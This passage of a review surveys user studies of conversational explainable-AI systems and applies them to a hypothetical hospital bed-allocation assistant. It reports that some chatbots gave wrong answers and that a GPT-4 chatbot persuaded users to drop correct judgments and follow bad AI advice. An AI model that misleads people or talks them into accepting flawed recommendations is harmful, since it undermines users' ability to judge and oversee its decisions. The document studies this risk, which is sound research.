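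In a similar follow-up experiment with 60 people, 20 talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to the original LLaVa-1.5, and 20 reread the explanation. Averaged over four explanation methods, the share of correct choices rose by 21 percentage points with EMCEE, 8 with the original model and 2 with rereading. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.007). But only five people in each group saw each kind of explanation, too few to show which kinds benefit most from a conversation.

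Three annotators checked 30 of EMCEE's answers and judged between 13% and 20% to be factually wrong, depending on the type of question. Even so, people's trust in the explanation methods rose by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale after they talked to EMCEE. Most participants probably couldn't tell which answers were wrong. One false answer in the practice conversations was that Grad-CAM has no limitations. The second program caught it, but a user who believed it would have trusted the heat maps too much.

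### The same answers in a menu or a report

In both of these experiments, the people who talked got more information than those who reread. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) instead compared two groups given the same information about a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group picked questions from a menu and read each answer in a chat window. The other received a report containing all the answers.

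Both groups began by judging a set of cases without help. They then studied examples with explanations and finally predicted the classifier's output for the original cases. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the results of 107.

The two groups did about equally well at the start, but the menu group did better in the final test (p = 0.004). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the menu group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The menu group wasn't significantly more confident, didn't rate its understanding significantly higher, and did no better on the practice questions that followed each explanation.

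This is the best evidence that choosing questions helps in itself, but there are two other possible reasons for the result. The menu showed one answer at a time, so people might have benefited from reading in small portions. Comparing the menu with a report whose sections open one by one would test this. The researchers also excluded people who justified a final prediction by "work-life balance", a meaningless variable added as an attention check. This would have removed some people who had paid attention but misunderstood the classifier, which could have biased the comparison if more of them were in one group.

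The researchers also compared the 15 menu users who improved most with the 15 who improved least. The most improved users more often asked what would happen if one attribute changed, and typically began by asking which attributes mattered most. Both groups rated answers about changing one attribute the least useful. Good learners may simply ask better questions, so we can't conclude that steering everyone towards these questions would help.

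### A chatbot against well-chosen written answers

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model. They had deliberately trained the model on too little data, and it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. Everyone saw graphs of how each factor affected the prediction. One group could also question a chatbot built on an OpenAI language model, while the comparison group could read answers to questions people had commonly asked in a pretest.

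Participants practised on 16 examples, with feedback, before the test. Neither group could use its assistant during the test.

| Measure | Chatbot | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of these differences was significant, and all were under 0.2 standard deviations. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model, whose average error was 120.6.

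Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change the result much, but their study is too small to support this. With 21 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one from talking to human experts. Participants also made only modest use of the assistants, so the experiment may have measured the effect of offering people a chatbot more than the effect of having a conversation with one.

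### When explanations persuade people to follow bad advice

These experiments mostly tested what people had learned. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) examined whether people knew when to follow an AI's advice. Its 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time.

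The first group got only the advice. A second could explore five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, and a third could get the same explanations by choosing questions from a chatbot's menu. The fourth group's chatbot also compared the explanations with the reasons people had given for their first decision. The fifth group could type any question to a GPT-4-based chatbot that used the same explanation tools.

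| Group | Final decisions that were correct | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Menu chatbot that used their reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
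| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. The GPT-4 group kept its correct answers significantly less often than the dashboard group (by about 0.5 standard deviations) and the advice-only group (1.2). The GPT-4 group and the menu chatbot groups did not differ significantly.

The final decisions were about equally accurate in all five groups, because the additional bad advice people followed offset the additional good advice they followed. On average, every group did worse than someone who always followed the AI.

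The GPT-4 group also scored lowest on a test of understanding, which compared the three facts participants said had influenced them most with the facts that most influenced the AI. The test is imperfect because someone who understood the AI but disagreed with it would also score low. But the GPT-4 group accepted the AI's advice in 89% of its final decisions, so such disagreement is unlikely to explain its low score.

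In their main tests, He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding or trust between the dashboard and the menu chatbots. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation can improve both compared with a dashboard. They added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the experiment, so another study should repeat the comparison with that group. They suspect that explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, and that more fluent conversation strengthened it.

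### Wrong conclusions from correct explanations

People can also misread an explanation that is entirely correct. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about an AI that scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. They showed each person three correct explanations of one applicant's score, then asked questions that some of the explanations couldn't answer. People seldom recognised this, and made assumptions to fill the gap:

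| What the explanation showed | What people wrongly concluded | How many |
|---|---|---|
| How much each fact had raised or lowered the score | How the score would change if that fact changed | 4 of 9 |
| The smallest changes that would give a better score | The facts that had to change were the most important to the current score | 7 of 9 |
| A curve of the score as one fact changed | The shape of the curve showed how important the fact was | 9 of 9 |
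| The same curve | The trend would hold for other applicants | 9 of 9 |

One person saw that three facts had lowered the score and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a fact's contribution to the current score doesn't show what would happen if its value rose.

Participants then saw all three explanations together on a dashboard, which included the information they had been missing, but many kept their earlier conclusions. Some had misread the first explanation and took a second as confirmation when it happened to agree with their misreading. An ordinary chatbot, which answered questions by showing the appropriate explanation, often failed to correct these misunderstandings too. One participant still believed that the facts in the smallest set of changes were the important ones, even after reading an explanation of importance.

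The researchers therefore built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator. When someone asks a question that the explanation on the screen can't answer, the chatbot tells them so, explains why, and shows them an explanation that can.

They tested this online with 316 people. One group saw an explanation with a short description of what it showed. A second could also question a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Navigator. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". This is how often people recognised that:

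| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that pointed out limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each fact | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve for one fact | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The Navigator substantially reduced the errors, but people still drew unsupported conclusions in more than a third of cases. They also did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" every time.

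No group in the online study used an ordinary chatbot. The interviews suggest that one would have helped less than the Navigator, but they involved only nine people and had no comparison group. The Navigator also had an advantage in the test because its developers had given it a list of common misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered similar ones. It might help less with misreadings that nobody had anticipated.

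Warnings can also make an explanation less satisfying. People who only learned about the limits of the explanation of each fact's contribution understood it better than people who had no chatbot, but rated it as less detailed. The full Navigator did not have this effect, perhaps because it gave people the information they asked for.

### Why the results differ

The results depend partly on what the comparison group received:

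| Experiment | Form of conversation | Comparison | Main test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Free questions to a human expert | Rereading the explanation | 12 points more improvement with conversation |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Free questions to EMCEE | Rereading the explanation | 19 points more improvement with conversation |
| Mindlin and colleagues, 2024 | Questions from a menu | A report with the same answers | Better understanding with the menu |
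| Kruschel and colleagues, 2026 | Free questions to a language model | Written answers to common questions | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues, 2025 | Free questions to GPT-4 | A dashboard | Worse understanding and more misplaced reliance with GPT-4 |
| Xuan and colleagues, 2026 | Free questions, with guidance on limits | One explanation and a short note | 37 to 44 points better at recognising what it can't show |

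Conversation helped most clearly when the comparison group got little or no new information. Its advantage over material that already answers people's likely questions is less certain.

Answer quality also matters, since people learned more from EMCEE than from the less accurate model it was based on. But this can't explain the poor results with GPT-4, a far stronger model than LLaVa-1.5. A more likely reason is that He and colleagues' participants could see a recommendation. A chatbot that explains a recommendation can teach people how the AI works, but it can also persuade them to accept the recommendation. A test without a recommendation measures only how much people learn. Kruschel and colleagues' participants also worked with a faulty model, but the researchers had warned them about it and shown them its mistakes, which may have made them more careful.

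People who can type any question can ask about things the developers hadn't thought to explain, such as what a deep-learning model is. A menu limits them to prepared questions, but it can suggest useful ones that a newcomer wouldn't think of. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who used the menu chatbots did better on the test of understanding than those who could ask GPT-4 anything. However, the systems also worded their answers differently, so the menu may not be the reason.

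Earlier studies relied more on ratings. Wijekoon and colleagues asked 54 people to use a chatbot about loan decisions, and only 29 of them could ask for follow-up explanations. Those 29 gave more positive ratings and fewer neutral or negative ones. However, the researchers compared the number of responses in groups of 25 and 29, which inflates the larger group's positive total. The larger group's chatbot also added a written description to every explanation. Both groups used a chatbot, so the study tested follow-ups and did not compare conversation with static text.

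Another early system, ConvXAI, let people discuss an AI's feedback on their scientific writing. According to Zhang and colleagues, its developers observed improvements in productivity and sentence quality. These results don't show whether people understood the AI better.

There is much less evidence about experts. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), five people with healthcare backgrounds used both a chatbot and a dashboard to examine predictions of heart disease. The chatbot was easier to start using and made it clearer which patient an answer was about. The dashboard let them see information about one patient and the whole model at the same time. The participants had no clear favourite, and all three who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the two. Five people are too few to show whether either tool improves decisions.

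Even experts may misjudge how much to trust an AI. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which some relied too much on an AI's advice and others too little.

### What happens over a whole conversation

In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that researchers should study the whole exchange instead of asking people to rate a single explanation. In one of their scenarios, a student makes the same algebra mistake three times, and an AI tutor gives the same correct explanation each time. Someone who read that explanation once might rate it highly, but repeating it doesn't help the student, who has misunderstood which term to isolate. A human tutor would notice the pattern and try something else.

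The interviews about credit limits support this argument. People's first interpretation affected how they understood later explanations, so a correct explanation could fail because of what they already believed. Rating each explanation separately would not have shown this.

The criticism is less fair to experiments that test people after a whole conversation, as most of those in the table do. These experiments usually don't measure when people's understanding changed. Mindlin and colleagues came closest to doing so by examining the order of people's questions. Researchers could also ask people to predict the system's next decision after every few turns, though frequent testing might affect what they learn.

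Mathur and Desai also believe that an explanation's timing, tone and conversational personality affect how people understand it. None of these experiments varied any of these features while keeping the information the same, so this claim remains untested. The Navigator succeeded by adding information about an explanation's limits, and its developers didn't test different tones.

Mathur and Desai suggest also measuring how likeable, empathetic and responsive a system seems. Researchers should use these measures carefully, because a chatbot could score well on all three while persuading people to follow bad advice. Mathur and Desai recognise this danger in another scenario, where a travel assistant justifies a recommendation by mentioning the user's earlier preferences. The user is satisfied but can't tell whether those preferences affected the recommendation.

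### From classifiers to agents that act

None of these conversations was about an agent that acts over time. Winikoff's participants read explanations of a robot and a drone but couldn't ask questions. In Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft experiment, participants could choose questions from a menu, but no group read the same answers as a fixed text.

The risk of misplaced trust will probably carry over, because it seems to come from how people respond to a recommendation and a plausible explanation. An operator who doubts a suggested bed could talk to the assistant, hear several sensible reasons and drop a justified objection. The assistant could reduce this risk by also giving the reasons against its suggestion and saying what it hasn't checked.

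People will probably also read too much into an agent's answers. The assistant's first answer about bed 202b, for example, could make a nurse think that the age rule was the only obstacle. The assistant could prevent this by adding, "This is one reason. I haven't checked whether there are others."

Some mistakes will differ, since a nurse who reads a proof in ordinary sentences can't misjudge the slope of a curve. But a correct answer can become outdated when the agent's surroundings change. An operator who learns at nine o'clock that 103a is unsuitable may still believe it at noon, after the patient in the next bed has gone home. Guidance for an agent would therefore need to include when an answer was true as well as what it can't show.

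The measured gains in understanding are less likely to transfer to the bed assistant. Participants in Mindlin and colleagues' study learned to predict a classifier that always gives the same result for the same facts. To predict the bed assistant, people would also need to know who is on the ward, which exceptions staff have made and which allocations are already in place, so a conversation about one decision might teach them little about the next.

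Conversation could also have a bigger advantage with agents because their decisions can raise more questions than a report can cover. The report in Mindlin and colleagues' experiment had to answer only seven types of question about each case. A report that answered every possible question about a week of bed allocations would be far too long to read, so staff would need a way to ask for the parts they wanted. A searchable log might be enough for simple facts, but it couldn't rerun the optimiser to answer "why not 103a?"

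People can also tell an agent things it doesn't know, as when the nurse's exception changed which bed patient8 got. Participants in these experiments couldn't correct the classifier's facts or rules, so the experiments didn't test what may be a major benefit of conversation on a ward.

In a study by He and colleagues, participants took almost twice as long with the GPT-4 chatbot as with the dashboard, and made no better decisions. The extra time might be worthwhile for a difficult case, but probably not for every routine allocation.

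The trial proposed for the bed assistant could measure these benefits and drawbacks by adding a third group. This group would see a fixed page listing every reason for and against the suggested bed, and could correct the ward's records by hand. If people who could question the assistant still rejected more bad suggestions than this group, the conversation itself would probably be the reason.
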